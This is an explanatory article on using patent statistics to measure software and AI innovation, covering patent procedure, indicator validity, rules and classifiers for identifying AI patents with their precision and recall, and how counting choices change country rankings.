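# Measuring AI and Software Innovation with Patent Data: Methods, Validity and Country Rankings

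## What a patent records and what economists want to measure

Patent statistics are counts, shares and averages that economists, governments and statistical offices draw from patent office files to measure invention. A patent is a legal right, granted by a government office, to stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention in that office's territory for a limited period, generally 20 years from the filing date. In exchange, the owner has to publish how the invention works. This process leaves a public, dated file on each invention in a fairly standard format. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that gathers figures from patent offices, counted a record 3.9 million patent applications in 2025, 6% more than in 2024 (WIPO, 2026). Computer technology is the largest field, with 13% of the applications published in 2024, according to Xinhua's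 *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026).

Economists turned to patent data partly because they had few alternatives. In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, the survey that most later work starts from, Zvi Griliches (1990) concluded that patent data remain a unique resource for studying technical change, but he also called them "a mirage of wonderful plentitude and objectivity". Both descriptions are fair because of how patents come into being.

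### The life of a patent

Suppose engineers at a Korean company find a way to shrink a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI systems, so that it runs on a phone. The company's lawyers write a patent application with a title, an abstract, a description detailed enough for a skilled engineer to reproduce the method, and a list of claims, which define what competitors may not do without permission. Only the claims determine what the patent protects. If the description discusses the whole phone but the claims cover one way of rounding numbers, the company has rights only to that way of rounding.

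The company files first at home, with the Korean patent office. Statisticians call the first filing anywhere in the world the priority application, and its date the priority date. The *Patent Statistics Manual* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2009), which proposes common rules for compiling patent statistics, treats that date as the closest to the invention.

A Korean patent has no force in Germany or the United States. Under the Paris Convention of 1883, the company has 12 months to file the same invention in other countries and keep its original filing date, called the priority date. It can also file a single application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which WIPO administers. This lets it put off the separate national filings, with their fees and translations, until 30 months after the priority date, by which time it should have a better idea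 of whether the method is worth the expense. A PCT application does not lead to a world patent, because none exists. Applicants filed about 275,900 PCT applications in 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026).

If the company ends up with applications for the same invention in Korea, Japan, the United States and Europe, the four documents form one patent family. A statistician would therefore count four documents but only one family. Databases also define families differently. Some group only documents with exactly the same priority filings, while others include documents linked indirectly, through another document that shares a priority filing with each.

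Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after its priority date, though some countries publish only after grant. Until publication, outsiders cannot read the application, and statistics broken down by technology cannot include it. The European Patent Office (EPO) normally publishes the application with a search report, which is an examiner's list of earlier documents relevant to the invention, according to its *Overview of the procedure for the grant of a European patent*.

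Those documents matter because the examiner must decide whether the method is new, whether it would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, whether industry can use it, and whether the law allows patents on that kind of thing. The earlier patents and scientific articles that the applicant or examiner lists become the patent's citations. A citation to an earlier patent links the two inventions and counts as a forward citation for the earlier one. Economists have long used forward citations as a sign that the cited invention was important.

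The examiner also assigns codes from the International Patent Classification (IPC) and the more detailed Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which sort inventions by technical principle so that later examiners can find them. Economists want to sort inventions by industry and product, and these categories rarely match the patent classes. Jacob Schmookler, the American economist who pioneered this field in the 1950s, found a water pistol and a holy water dispenser in the same subclass, because both dispense liquid. The Korean method would probably get a code for neural networks, which would not show whether phone makers, hospitals or banks end up using it.

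Patent offices grant or refuse an application two to eight years after filing, and success rates vary widely between offices. Griliches reports that of about 104,000 applications filed in the United States in 1980, the office had granted about 65,000 by the end of 1984 and another 1,400 by the end of 1988. In the same period the success rate was over 90% in France, about 80% in Britain and 35% in Germany. These differences mostly reflect the offices' different standards rather than the ability of inventors.

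After a patent is granted, its owner must pay fees to keep it in force. In the United States these fall due three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after grant, according to the patent office's page *Maintain Your Patent*. A large company now pays $2,150, $4,040 and $8,280, according to BPM Legal's *Patent application filing fees*. These are small sums for a company with a valuable monopoly, so the decision to let a patent lapse is one of the few moments when an owner reveals what it is worth. *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, cites a study by James Bessen of US patents granted in 1994, which found that owners gave up 20% of them after four years and almost 60% before the end of the term.

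### From research spending to productivity

Research leads to economic growth roughly as follows. A company spends money on research and development (R&D). Some projects fail, and others produce new knowledge, part of which the company patents. Some of the patented inventions go into products or production methods. If these are good enough, customers get more for their money, other firms cut their costs, and the economy produces more from the same labour and capital.

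The OECD describes a patent as an intermediate step, both an output of R&D and an input to innovation, meaning the work of making and selling something new. Many patents never lead to innovation in this sense. In PATVAL, a 2005 survey cited in the OECD's manual, owners made no industrial or commercial use of about 40% of the patents, including 18.7% held to block competitors and 17.4% that were "sleeping patents", not used for any purpose.

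Griliches and Ariel Pakes turned the path into a small model, and it is worth going through because it shows what a patent count can and can't establish. Let R be research spending, K the new economically valuable knowledge, P the number of patents, and Z some outcome of interest, such as productivity, profit or a firm's stock market value. Then:

K = R + u

P = aK + v

Z = bK + e

The terms a and b are constants. The term u stands for luck and for knowledge that comes from outside formal research, v for everything that makes patenting differ from knowledge (such as a preference for secrecy or an active legal department), and e for all other influences on the outcome. Economists want to measure K but cannot observe it.

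Research spending is observable, so its correlation with patents can help show how well P stands in for K. Substituting the first equation into the second gives P = aR + au + v. Two sources of error, u and v, separate patents from research spending, but only v separates patents from knowledge. If the errors are independent of each other, the correlation between patents and R&D is therefore a lower bound on the correlation between patents and knowledge.

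That floor is high across firms but low for a single firm over time. Across firms, Griliches puts the typical R-squared between patents and R&D, the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other, at about 0.9, and the link remains after adjusting for firm size. For the same firm over time, the R-squared is about 0.3. Patents therefore distinguish quite well between firms that do a lot of research and firms that do little, but much less well between a firm's good and bad years. Griliches concedes that inventions differ enormously in value, and that the floor does not hold if patents pick up some fraction of them regardless of value.

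In a slightly richer version of the model, an inventor applies for a patent only when the right seems worth more than it costs. Suppose a firm has 100 successful projects whose patent rights would be worth between $0 and $100,000, spread evenly. If a patent costs $40,000 in fees, lawyers' time and disclosed secrets, the firm files 60 applications. If the cost drops to $20,000, it files 80, a third more, for the same 100 projects.

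The "economic contribution" of patents can mean at least three things, which are often confused. Inventive output is K, the amount of new useful knowledge. Private value is what the patent earns for its owner. The productivity effect is what the invention does for the whole economy, including users and rivals who never paid for it.

These can differ widely. If the Korean company could have kept its lead by secrecy alone, the patent right is worth little to it even though the method is worth a lot. A patent that the company holds only to block a rival has private value but may well lower productivity. The word "quality" is also ambiguous. OECD's *Measuring the Technological and Economic Value of Patents* (2015) notes that a patent attorney may mean a clearly written document, a legal scholar may mean a patent that survives a challenge in court, and an economist may mean one that rewards invention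 while letting knowledge spread.

Raw patent counts are least reliable as a measure of productivity. Clancy compares annual US patent applications with growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Productivity growth fell sharply in the 1970s while applications stayed flat. Both rose from 1980 to 2000, and then productivity growth sank to new lows as applications reached new highs. Over the whole period the two series are negatively correlated. Counts that give more weight to valuable patents fit noticeably better, so Clancy does not dismiss patents as a measure, but a rising raw total is not good evidence of rising productivity.

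### Three tests of an indicator

A useful indicator has to do three things, for which the short names here are coverage, tracking and comparability.

Coverage means that an indicator includes what it is supposed to measure and little else. Patents miss inventions that firms keep secret or give away, and they include many for which there was no demand. Coverage also depends on the question, so the same patent count may cover inventive output tolerably but the effect on productivity hardly at all.

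An indicator tracks something if it rises and falls when that thing does. Griliches traced the decline in US patent grants in the 1970s to tight budgets at the Patent Office, which left it unable to process applications at the old rate. The decline was easy to mistake for a sign that Americans were running out of ideas.

Comparability means that one unit counts for about the same in different fields and countries. It can fail between offices, as the German and French grant rates show, so the OECD advises analysts to compare countries on data from a single office or a single set of offices. Comparability can also fail within one office. In the 1970s a US government unit translated patent codes into industries and assigned every engine patent to both cars and aircraft. Japan then appeared to be patenting aircraft technology at a high and growing rate, although its aircraft industry was rudimentary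 and almost all of the patents were for car engines. The underlying documents were correct, but readers of the published table had no way to spot the error.

### How patents became an indicator

In the early 1950s, Schmookler published some of the first estimates of total factor productivity growth for the United States and tried to explain that growth with patent totals, but he found hardly any relation between the two. From then on he treated patents as an index of inventive activity, closer to an input than an output. This was useful because no general statistics on R&D spending existed before the late 1950s. At a conference in Minnesota soon afterwards, Griliches recalled, Schmookler, Simon Kuznets and Barkev Sanders were already debating whether patent statistics were valid.

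From the late 1970s, computers allowed Griliches and his colleagues at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) to work on a larger scale. They matched US patents to the accounts and share prices of about 2,600 manufacturing firms, and most of the R&D correlations above come from that effort. Manuel Trajtenberg then addressed the large differences in importance between patents. In a 1990 study of medical CT scanners, he weighted each patent by the citations it later received, and the weighted count tracked the social gains from new scanners far better than the plain count did. He later worked with Adam Jaffe and Bronwyn Hall to build a public file of US patents and their citations, which made this kind of analysis feasible for graduate students.

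The main producers of patent statistics today are public bodies. WIPO publishes yearly totals worldwide and for the PCT system. The OECD maintains the manual and counts triadic families, which are inventions whose owners seek protection in the United States, Europe and Japan. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) and the EPO release their own records, and since 2006 the EPO has also sold PATSTAT, a database that covers nearly all the world's offices. The US National Science Board reports patents in its *Science and Engineering Indicators*, and Stanford University's annual AI Index counts AI patents by country. These bodies count different things, so they can rank the same countries differently without error. Three decades after Griliches's survey, Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho (2021), in *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics*, still described the uses and limitations of patent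 statistics as a core issue.

### Why software and AI are hard cases

The method was developed around machines and chemicals and suits software less well, partly because software companies have good alternatives to patents. According to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, copyright protects a program automatically as soon as it is written, though it covers the code and not the idea behind it. WIPO adds that many companies copyright the version that machines run while keeping the readable source code secret. An AI company can also let customers use a model over the internet without giving them any part of it. A patent would require the company to disclose its technique in return for a right it might struggle to enforce, since it can't easily see what runs on a rival's servers.

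*Global Trends in Patenting*, part of the 2008 edition of the US National Science Board's indicators, contrasts drug companies, which patent heavily and spend years on each breakthrough, with software companies, which patent less and move in quicker, smaller steps. A country strong in software may therefore look less inventive in patent data than one strong in drugs.

Patent counts also depend on the law. In many countries mathematical methods and computer programs are generally not patentable, and some countries require an invention to have a "technical character" while others do not. The Korean method is a piece of mathematics that makes a phone use less memory, so one examiner could refuse it as mathematics while an examiner elsewhere accepts it as an improvement to the phone. The law also changes over time, and the OECD lists software among the subjects that some countries have made patentable.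 When a country makes such a change, the patent count jumps even if programmers are inventing no more than before.

Patent data are also out of date when they appear. Applications are published after 18 months, and in that time annual filings rise by about half in a field growing 30% a year, but by less than 5% in a field growing 3% a year. The delay therefore distorts the figures most in fast-growing fields, which are the ones governments are most anxious about. WIPO's November 2026 figures gave total applications for 2025, but the breakdown by field stopped at 2024. Analysts who count grants instead must wait two to eight years, and by then the company may well have replaced the method.

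Finally, the gains from software often appear in industries other than the inventor's. Griliches illustrated the problem with a new plough invented by a chemical company. The invention belongs to chemicals when measuring the returns to research, to farm equipment when identifying who will make the plough, and to agriculture when measuring whose productivity improves. A method for running neural networks more efficiently could belong to almost any industry that uses computers. Before tracing where such a method is used, analysts must decide whether its patent counts as an AI patent. No patent law defines that category, so they have had to write their own rules.

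## Deciding which patents are about software or AI

Almost any rule would count the Korean method for shrinking a neural network as an AI patent. A washing machine that uses a small neural network to estimate the weight of the laundry is harder to classify, because the new part may be the network, the sensor or the drum. An analyst studying how far AI has spread will want to include the washing machine, but one asking which country builds the best models will not. Much of the disagreement between AI patent counts comes from cases like this.

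A rule's accuracy can be described by its precision, the share of flagged patents that belong to the category, and its recall, the share of patents in the category that it flags. If a field contains 1,000 AI patents and a rule flags 500 patents, 400 of them correctly, the rule's precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Narrow rules tend to have high precision and low recall, and broad rules the reverse. Both measures depend on people deciding by hand which patents are about AI, which they do rather poorly.

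### Software: codes or keywords

Economists first faced this problem with software. Stuart Graham and David Mowery (2003), in *Intellectual Property Protection in the U.S. Software Industry*, used classification codes to identify software patents. They looked at the patents of the largest US producers of packaged software and selected the IPC groups where these firms patented most. Most of the groups fall under G06F, which covers digital data processing, and a few cover data recognition and digital communication. They counted any patent in those groups as a software patent, whoever owned it.

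James Bessen and Robert Hunt (2007), in *An Empirical Look at Software Patents*, searched the text instead. Their rule counts a patent as software if its description contains the word "software", or both "computer" and "program". It then drops patents with words such as "chip", "semiconductor" or "circuit" in the title, since these are probably hardware, and patents that mention "antigen" or "chromatography", since biologists often mention a computer program in passing. Bessen and Hunt checked the rule against a random sample of patents that they had read themselves. About 84% of the patents it flagged were software (precision), and it found about 78% of the software patents in the sample (recall).

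Graham and Mowery started from software companies, so their codes cover the kind of software those companies patent. The keyword rule also catches software inside cars, cameras and washing machines. Using it, Bessen and Hunt found that manufacturers held most software patents and software publishers only about 5%. A country with large car and electronics industries should therefore look stronger in software under the keyword rule than under the codes.

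Keyword searches also become less reliable as the language of patents changes. Bessen and Hunt tested theirs on patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Since then, patent lawyers have routinely stated that an invention may run in hardware or software, so the same search on recent patents probably has much lower precision. Classification codes avoid this problem because examiners assign them, but patent offices revise the codes.

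### Ways of finding AI patents

**Classification codes.** The CPC has a subclass, G06N, for computer systems based on specific computational models, including neural networks. Searching by code takes little effort and works for nearly every patent office in the world, but it is hard to decide which codes to include beyond the obvious ones. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) takes its AI codes from WIPO's 2019 list. That list has codes for neural networks in image analysis, but also, under augmented and mixed reality, the code for head-up displays, which may or may not contain any AI. Code lists also need updating. When USPTO researchers wanted to extend their AI dataset beyond 2019, the office had replaced many of the codes in their original searches, so they had to write new searches.

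**Keywords.** Iain Cockburn and colleagues published a widely copied list of search terms in 2018, covering symbolic systems ("pattern recognition"), learning ("neural networks", "deep learning") and robotics ("computer vision"). Anyone can repeat such a search and see what it leaves out. A list from 2018 has no entry for large language models, for example. Adding "transformer", the name of the network design behind those models, would also bring in many patents on electrical equipment.

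WIPO's 2019 rule combines codes and keywords, counting a vague code only when an AI term also appears. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) similarly combines CPC groups with a list of AI words and phrases. The OECD designed the method so that analysts can easily add new vocabulary and codes, and it extended the list to cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code. An earlier OECD study of US patents stopped at 2018, before the generative AI wave. WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report* on generative AI supplemented keywords and classes with AI search tools.

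**Citations to science.** This method counts a patent as AI if it cites AI research papers. It treats AI as a product of academic research, which is fair for much of machine learning. But citing habits differ by field. Drug and chemical patents cite many papers, while a software patent may cite none.

**Trained classifiers.** Researchers collect examples of AI and non-AI patents, train a model to tell them apart, and run it on the remaining patents. The best-known result is the USPTO's Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset. *Inventing AI* (Toole, Pairolero and colleagues, 2020) describes the method behind the first version, which used a separate model for each of eight components of AI: machine learning, evolutionary computation, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, and AI hardware.

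For machine learning, the team began with a seed set of 959 patent documents that several classification systems agreed on. It then set aside 61,079 documents closely linked to the seeds: members of the same patent families, documents that cite the seeds or are cited by them, and documents with codes at least 50 times as common among the seeds as in general. Another round of following citations and families removed 470,598 more. From the remaining 11.2 million documents, the team drew 15,000 at random as the anti-seed set, its examples of patents that are not machine learning. It reasoned that a document so far from any seed is very unlikely to belong.

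The team then trained a neural network to separate seeds from anti-seeds using the abstract, claims and citations. The network estimates the probability that any other document is about machine learning, and the team counted those at 50% or more. A document that meets the threshold for any of the eight components counts as AI. This rule classified about 1.26 million of 11.7 million US documents, or 10.8%, as AI.

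### Four rules on the same patents

*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compares four of these approaches on the same US patents, granted from 1990 to 2019: Cockburn's keywords, citations to AI science, WIPO's codes and keywords, and the USPTO's classifier.

| Rule | Patents flagged | Growth 2000–09 | Growth 2010–19 | US share | Japanese share | University share |
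|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 39% | 377% | 62% | 14% | 5% |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 132% | 91% | 75% | 8% | 10% |
| WIPO codes and keywords | 158,652 | 121% | 302% | 65% | 15% | 4% |
| USPTO classifier | 595,047 | 116% | 107% | 72% | 10% | 3% |

The largest sample is eleven times the size of the smallest. Together, the four rules flagged about 732,000 patents, but all four agreed on only 10,062, or 1.37%. This is partly because the keyword rule flagged only 54,145 patents, so the four could have agreed on at most about 7% of the total. Even so, fewer than one in five of the keyword patents passed all three other rules. Hötte and colleagues also compared the rules in pairs, dividing the number of patents that both rules flagged by the number that at least one flagged. This overlap never rose much above 20% for any pair in any year.

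The trends differ too. All four samples grew, but the keyword and WIPO samples grew much faster after 2010 than in the decade before, while growth in the science and USPTO samples slowed. In 2020, a government might have concluded that AI invention was levelling off if it used only the USPTO sample, or booming if it used WIPO's. An earlier version of the study, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (2022), advised using several methods for this reason. That version's keyword sample had 67,187 patents, so the same team got two rather different totals even with the simplest rule.

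Some findings are the same under every rule. The United States leads by a wide margin, although these are all US patents, which favours American inventors. A few firms hold a large share. AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and spreads to many industries, like electricity. But Japan's share is nearly twice as large under WIPO's rule as under the science rule. The science rule also puts 16% of its AI patents in chemistry, against 1% to 3% for the others, probably because chemists cite so many papers.

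Hötte and colleagues do not try to say which rule is best, and their comparison could not settle it, because low overlap shows only that the rules differ. Finding out which one is wrong requires reading the patents.

### What happened when examiners read the patents

Toole and colleagues had patent examiners read 800 documents. The 368 that came from outside the training data are the best test of how the model performs on ordinary patents. The examiners found 40 AI documents among them. The model flagged 37 of the 368, and 15 of those were correct, so its precision was 40.5% (15/37) and its recall was 37.5% (15/40).

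The team recreated two rival rules and ran them on the same documents. WIPO's rule flagged six and got four right, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 10%. Cockburn's flagged none. The narrow rules missed nearly all the documents that examiners considered AI, and the broad one was wrong more often than right.

I would not lean too hard on any of these percentages, given how few documents lie behind them.

 

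The 40.5% precision has a standard 95% interval of about 26% to 56%. Disagreements among the examiners add to the uncertainty. Two of them read each of the 368 documents. They agreed that 31 were AI and 253 were not, and disagreed about the other 84. A fifth examiner settled these and accepted only nine as AI, for a total of 40. Accepting all 84 would have brought the total to 115, so the share of AI in the sample could be anywhere from 8% to 31%.

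Even so, a rule with these scores can give a good total. The number of correctly flagged patents equals the flagged total times precision, and it also equals the true total times recall. Therefore:

true total = flagged × precision / recall

Suppose the classifier flags 100,000 patents. At a precision of 40.5%, 40,500 of them are AI patents and 59,500 are not. At a recall of 37.5%, the true total is 40,500 / 0.375 = 108,000, so the classifier missed 67,500 AI patents. The count is still only 7% too low, because the wrongly flagged patents nearly offset the missed ones.

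These errors do not cancel out in data on individual firms or patents. In the examiners' sample, 40.5% of the flagged documents were AI, as were 25 of the 331 unflagged ones (7.6%). Suppose that AI patents really receive 30% more citations than other patents. Because both groups mix AI and non-AI patents, the measured gap between them would be only about 10%, an understatement that economists call attenuation bias. The error in a firm's patent count is harder to predict, because 80 of one company's 100 flagged patents may be real AI patents, while only ten of another company's 100 may be.

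The correction for totals also needs precision and recall to stay the same over time and across countries. If precision falls as lawyers add the term "machine learning" to ordinary patent applications, the count will grow faster than AI invention.

### The USPTO's second attempt

The anti-seed set is one likely cause of the low scores. The team drew it from documents far from any seed, so the model trained on clear cases of AI and clear cases of everything else, with little in between. *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime* (2024) calls these examples "easy" and addresses the problem by labeling documents close to the boundary.

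Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) adopted that idea in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*. They added the 1,147 documents that were hardest for an earlier model to classify, and graduate students in AI labelled these by hand. They also added recent AI patents and the documents on which the examiners had agreed, and switched to a language model trained on patent text.

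The new version flags about 50% more documents each year than the old one. The two versions disagreed on 55% of the 2.6 million documents that at least one of them flagged as AI. For machine learning, the figure was 70%. In 42% of the machine learning disagreements, one model gave the document at least a 90% chance of being AI while the other gave it 10% or less, so a model's high confidence is weak evidence that its prediction is correct.

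Pairolero and colleagues had reviewers read some of the 2019 documents on which the two versions disagreed. In deciding whether a document was about AI at all, the new version had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one, based on 30 documents. In a separate check, three reviewers each read 100 documents that only the new version had flagged, and judged 39% of them overall to be AI. The individual reviewers' figures ranged from 20% to 59%, so either the batches or the reviewers differed a lot.

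Since the new version's recall is higher than its precision, the formula above implies that it overcounts. The dataset includes the raw probabilities, so users can raise the threshold above 50%. The team estimates that a threshold of about 86% gives a realistic total, and that 93% reproduces the volume of the original dataset, though not the same list of patents.

### The classifier of Fang, Gu, Yan and Zhu

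Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, took a language model already adapted to patents and trained it further on the USPTO's labelled seeds and anti-seeds, holding back a fifth of them for testing. Precision was 97.0% and recall 91.3%. They compare these figures with the USPTO's 40.5% and 37.5% and conclude that their classifier is far more reliable. They then use it to compare Chinese and American patenting and the stock market's valuation of AI patents.

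The USPTO's numbers come from the 368 documents outside the training data, which examiners themselves struggled to classify, while those of Fang and colleagues come from seeds and anti-seeds, the clear cases. The USPTO's original model also did well on clear cases, flagging 95.5% of the seeds as AI and only 3.6% of the anti-seeds. Those scores are inflated because the model had trained on the same documents, but they show how easy the documents are to classify. The USPTO's update reports scores on held-back data for each component, although Fang and colleagues write that it reports no test performance. When harder documents were included, precision was 83% for machine learning and 57% for knowledge processing.

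Another reason for caution about the 97.0% is that precision depends on how common AI patents are in the data. The more non-AI patents there are, the more chances there are for false positives. Suppose the test set had 1,000 AI patents and 1,000 others. A recall of 91.3% would mean 913 correct flags, and a precision of 97.0% would mean about 28 false ones, a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Among 10,000 ordinary patents, of which 1,000 are AI, the classifier would again find 913 AI patents, but it would also flag 2.8% of the other 9,000, or about 254. Precision would drop to 913 out of 1,167, or 78%.

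In the test set, 492 of the 2,465 patents (20%) were about AI. Only 14 of the other 1,973 were false positives, a rate of 0.7%. If one patent in ten were about AI, precision would still be high, at about 93%.

However, that rate is for a single classifier. Fang and colleagues use a separate classifier for each AI component and count a patent as AI if any of the seven flags it (they dropped evolutionary computation, which had too few examples). An ordinary patent thus has seven chances to be wrongly flagged. The seven false-positive rates add up to about 5%. If the mistakes all fell on different patents, precision would be about two thirds when one in ten patents is AI. This is a rough bound because it rests on only 14 mistakes, but it suggests that the headline figure doesn't apply to the final list of AI patents. Harder patents near the boundary would presumably produce more mistakes than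 the anti-seeds did.

Because testing on a held-back sample is not enough, Fang and colleagues add two checks on the millions of patents that nobody has labelled. They sort US patents into four groups: those flagged by both their classifier and the USPTO's, by theirs only, by the USPTO's only, and by neither. They treat the patents flagged by both as almost certainly about AI, and test which of the two groups flagged by only one classifier is more similar to them.

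The first check uses citations. If 30% of one group's citations to outside patents go to the agreed AI group, which makes up 5% of all outside patents, the ratio is 6, so the link is six times as strong as chance would produce. They average the ratio over both directions. Patents that only their classifier flagged have stronger links to the agreed AI group than patents that only the USPTO's classifier flagged. In most components, the patents that only their classifier flagged also have weaker links to the patents that neither flagged.

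The second check compares vocabulary, giving little weight to words that are common in patents neither classifier flagged. Patents that only their classifier flagged are again more similar to the patents both flagged than patents that only the other classifier flagged, except in natural language processing.

The citation check is the better of the two, because their classifier uses only text and citations are separate evidence. The vocabulary check is partly circular, since a model trained on wording will pick patents with similar wording. A deeper problem with both checks is that the two classifiers learned from the same USPTO labels. The patents they agree on are likely to be those closest to the original seeds, so a classifier that stays close to the seeds will pass both tests even if it misses AI in unfamiliar fields. For example, a patent for a washing machine that uses AI probably cites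 other washing machine patents, so the citation check would not reveal that the classifier had missed it. The checks therefore support the claim that the new classifier produces fewer false positives than the USPTO's, but they provide very little evidence about recall.

For Chinese patents, Fang and colleagues apply the US-trained model to English versions of the abstracts and claims. The Chinese patents it flags as AI cite US AI patents more, and share more vocabulary with them, than those it does not flag. This is good evidence that the model can help identify Chinese AI patents. But comparing totals between the two countries requires the model to have the same precision and recall in both, which only a hand-labelled sample of Chinese patents could show.

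Wu, Min and colleagues also concluded that the labels need improvement. In *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, they found substantial limitations in the performance of widely used methods. They rebuilt the training data with the help of CPC codes, using a technique for cases with reliable positive examples but no reliable negative ones. Models trained on the cleaner labels did substantially better than existing approaches, including the USPTO's, and the team has released its predictions as a dataset called AIPat.

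Testing a classifier on newly labelled examples is just as useful. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation from Academic Research to Industrial Patents* (2025) describes a classifier that its developers tested on 6,000 new examples labelled by six experts. It found 99.2% of the AI patents (recall), but its accuracy was lower, with 90.8% of all examples classified correctly. Since it missed so few AI patents, nearly all of its roughly 550 mistakes must have been false alarms, which matters to anyone using it to count patents.

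### Choosing a rule and reporting what it does

The right rule for classifying patents depends on the question. For a national total or a trend, precision and recall should be about equal, so that wrongly included patents offset missed ones, and researchers should check that they stay equal over time. For studies of firms or of patent value, precision matters more, since every wrongly included patent dilutes the comparison. Studies of how AI spreads into other industries need high recall, because the patents that narrow rules miss are often those that apply AI.

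Sometimes the research question calls for a new category. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) separates patents into AI, traditional robots that follow fixed programs, and robots that use AI. A single AI category would have hidden the difference the study examines. However, its keywords for AI robots include "control theory", a term engineers used long before modern AI, so the boundary between traditional and AI robots still needs checking.

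Comparing countries also requires a rule that works equally well on each country's patents. The USPTO's dataset covers only US documents. Codes and keywords are easier to apply across countries, which is one reason Stanford's AI Index has used a code-and-keyword rule from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. But that rule finds far fewer patents. Pairolero and colleagues report that it found just over 10,000 granted patents and about 65,000 applications worldwide for 2020, while the original USPTO model, set to balance its errors, found nearly 150,000 documents in the United States alone. Readers comparing the two figures could easily mistake the difference in rules for a dramatic change in AI.

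A careful report names the rule used to identify software or AI patents, its version, the date of the search and any probability threshold. It also gives the rule's precision and recall, measured on a random sample of the patents it was applied to. At least two people read the sample, and the report states how often they disagreed. The sample has to include patents the rule did not flag, because only these show what it missed. A report that ranks countries needs a separate sample for each.

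The easiest safeguard is to repeat the analysis under two or three rules built on different principles, such as classification codes combined with keywords, a classifier, and citations to scientific papers. Two versions of the same classifier are not enough because they may make the same mistakes. The report should give the range of results alongside the preferred figure. In the data of Hötte and colleagues, the finding that the United States leads in AI patents at its own office would hold across the different rules, but the finding that AI patenting is slowing down would not.

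## Choosing what to count: office, document, country and date

After choosing a rule for identifying AI patents, analysts must still decide what counts as one patent, which country to credit and which year to assign. These decisions can reverse a ranking. According to WIPO's *Patents highlights*, applicants from China produced about ten times as many patent families as applicants from the United States in 2022. But among families from 2020 and 2021 that extended beyond the applicant's home country, applicants from the United States had about two thirds more than applicants from China.

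### Applications or grants

An application shows that someone thought an invention was worth the cost of filing, while a grant shows that an examiner found it new and not obvious. Application counts are available earlier and do not depend on how strict or busy examiners are, but they include inventions that no examiner has assessed.

Counts of applications and grants can give quite different pictures of the same office. In 2023 Indian residents filed 55% of the applications at the Indian office but received only 27% of its grants, according to *Patent and Trademark Indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (Roberge, 2026), which documents the patent figures in the US government's main statistical report on science. The office took about five years on average to examine an application, so most of its recent grants are for applications from a period when foreign companies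 such as Qualcomm and Samsung dominated its filings. A count of grants would miss much of the recent rise in Indian patenting.

For the United States, Roberge prefers counting granted patents over applications. Applicants can ask the office not to publish an application, and it publishes only about 70% of applications. The rest become public only if they are granted, so nobody outside the office knows the exact number of applications for a given year until seven or eight years later. Some published applications also lack the applicant's name or country.

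International totals avoid this problem because the offices report how many applications they received. But some offices report only a total. In 2024, about 20,600 applications had no information on the applicant's country, according to WIPO.

### Documents or families

Counting individual patent documents is quick and works for measuring how much protection companies seek. It is a poor way to count inventions, because companies file many of them in several countries. Patent offices also divide inventions differently, so an invention that needs one patent in one country may need several in another.

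Counting families largely solves both problems, and it changes the order of countries. The United States ranks second to China by applications filed worldwide but fourth by families, behind Japan and narrowly behind South Korea, because American companies tend to file each invention in many places. Family counts are less current because later members of a family keep being added for years, so the WIPO edition that has applications up to 2024 has families only up to 2022.

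### One office, several offices or the whole world

Patents counted at a single office have all gone through the same procedure under the same law, but the counts are affected by home bias, the tendency of inventors to file at their own country's office. If two countries each have 1,000 inventions, and their inventors file all of them at home and the best 200 at every other office, each country leads by 1,000 to 200 at its own office. At a third country's office they tie at 200 each.

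Some foreign applicants are closer to a market than others, which further complicates patent counts. Roberge warns that US patents overstate invention in Canada and Mexico as well as in the United States. In 2024, Canadian applicants filed 82.2% of their applications abroad and Israeli applicants 90.5%, mostly at the USPTO.

Many analysts count PCT applications because applicants everywhere follow one procedure, but some countries use the PCT much more than others. WIPO reports that 67.6% of the applications that Americans file abroad go through the PCT, against 33.6% for Canadians and 30.6% for Indians. A PCT ranking therefore misses most of the applications that Canadians and Indians file abroad.

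Many PCT applications also never lead to national filings. Chinese applicants filed 73,718 PCT applications in 2025 and American applicants filed 52,617. In 2024, American PCT applications led to 178,256 filings at national or regional offices and Chinese ones led to 66,039. This works out to about 3.4 national filings for each American PCT application and 0.9 for each Chinese one. The ratios are rough because the 2024 national filings stem from earlier PCT applications, but the gap is too large for timing to explain.

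A stricter method counts only inventions that their owners try to protect in several large markets. Triadic families, for example, which date from the 1990s, require filings in the United States, Europe and Japan. An invention that a Chinese company files in China, the United States and Europe but not in Japan does not qualify, which is one reason analysts have extended the idea to include the Chinese and South Korean offices. WIPO has a looser version, the foreign-oriented family.

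The argument for all these filters is that filing abroad is expensive, so companies do it only for inventions they value. The filters matter most for China, where 96.7% of families cover a single office. Market size may explain part of this, as critics of the filters usually argue, because companies with a huge home market have less need of foreign patents. But the American economy is larger still, and Americans file 46% of their applications abroad, compared with 6.9% for Chinese applicants. Government incentives to file at home probably matter too.

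Filters also favour small, rich countries with large multinationals. More than 70% of Swiss and Dutch patent families cover at least two offices, and Switzerland files slightly more applications abroad than the United Kingdom. Filtered counts track commercially important inventions reasonably well, but they are a poor measure of how much inventing goes on.

### Which country gets the patent

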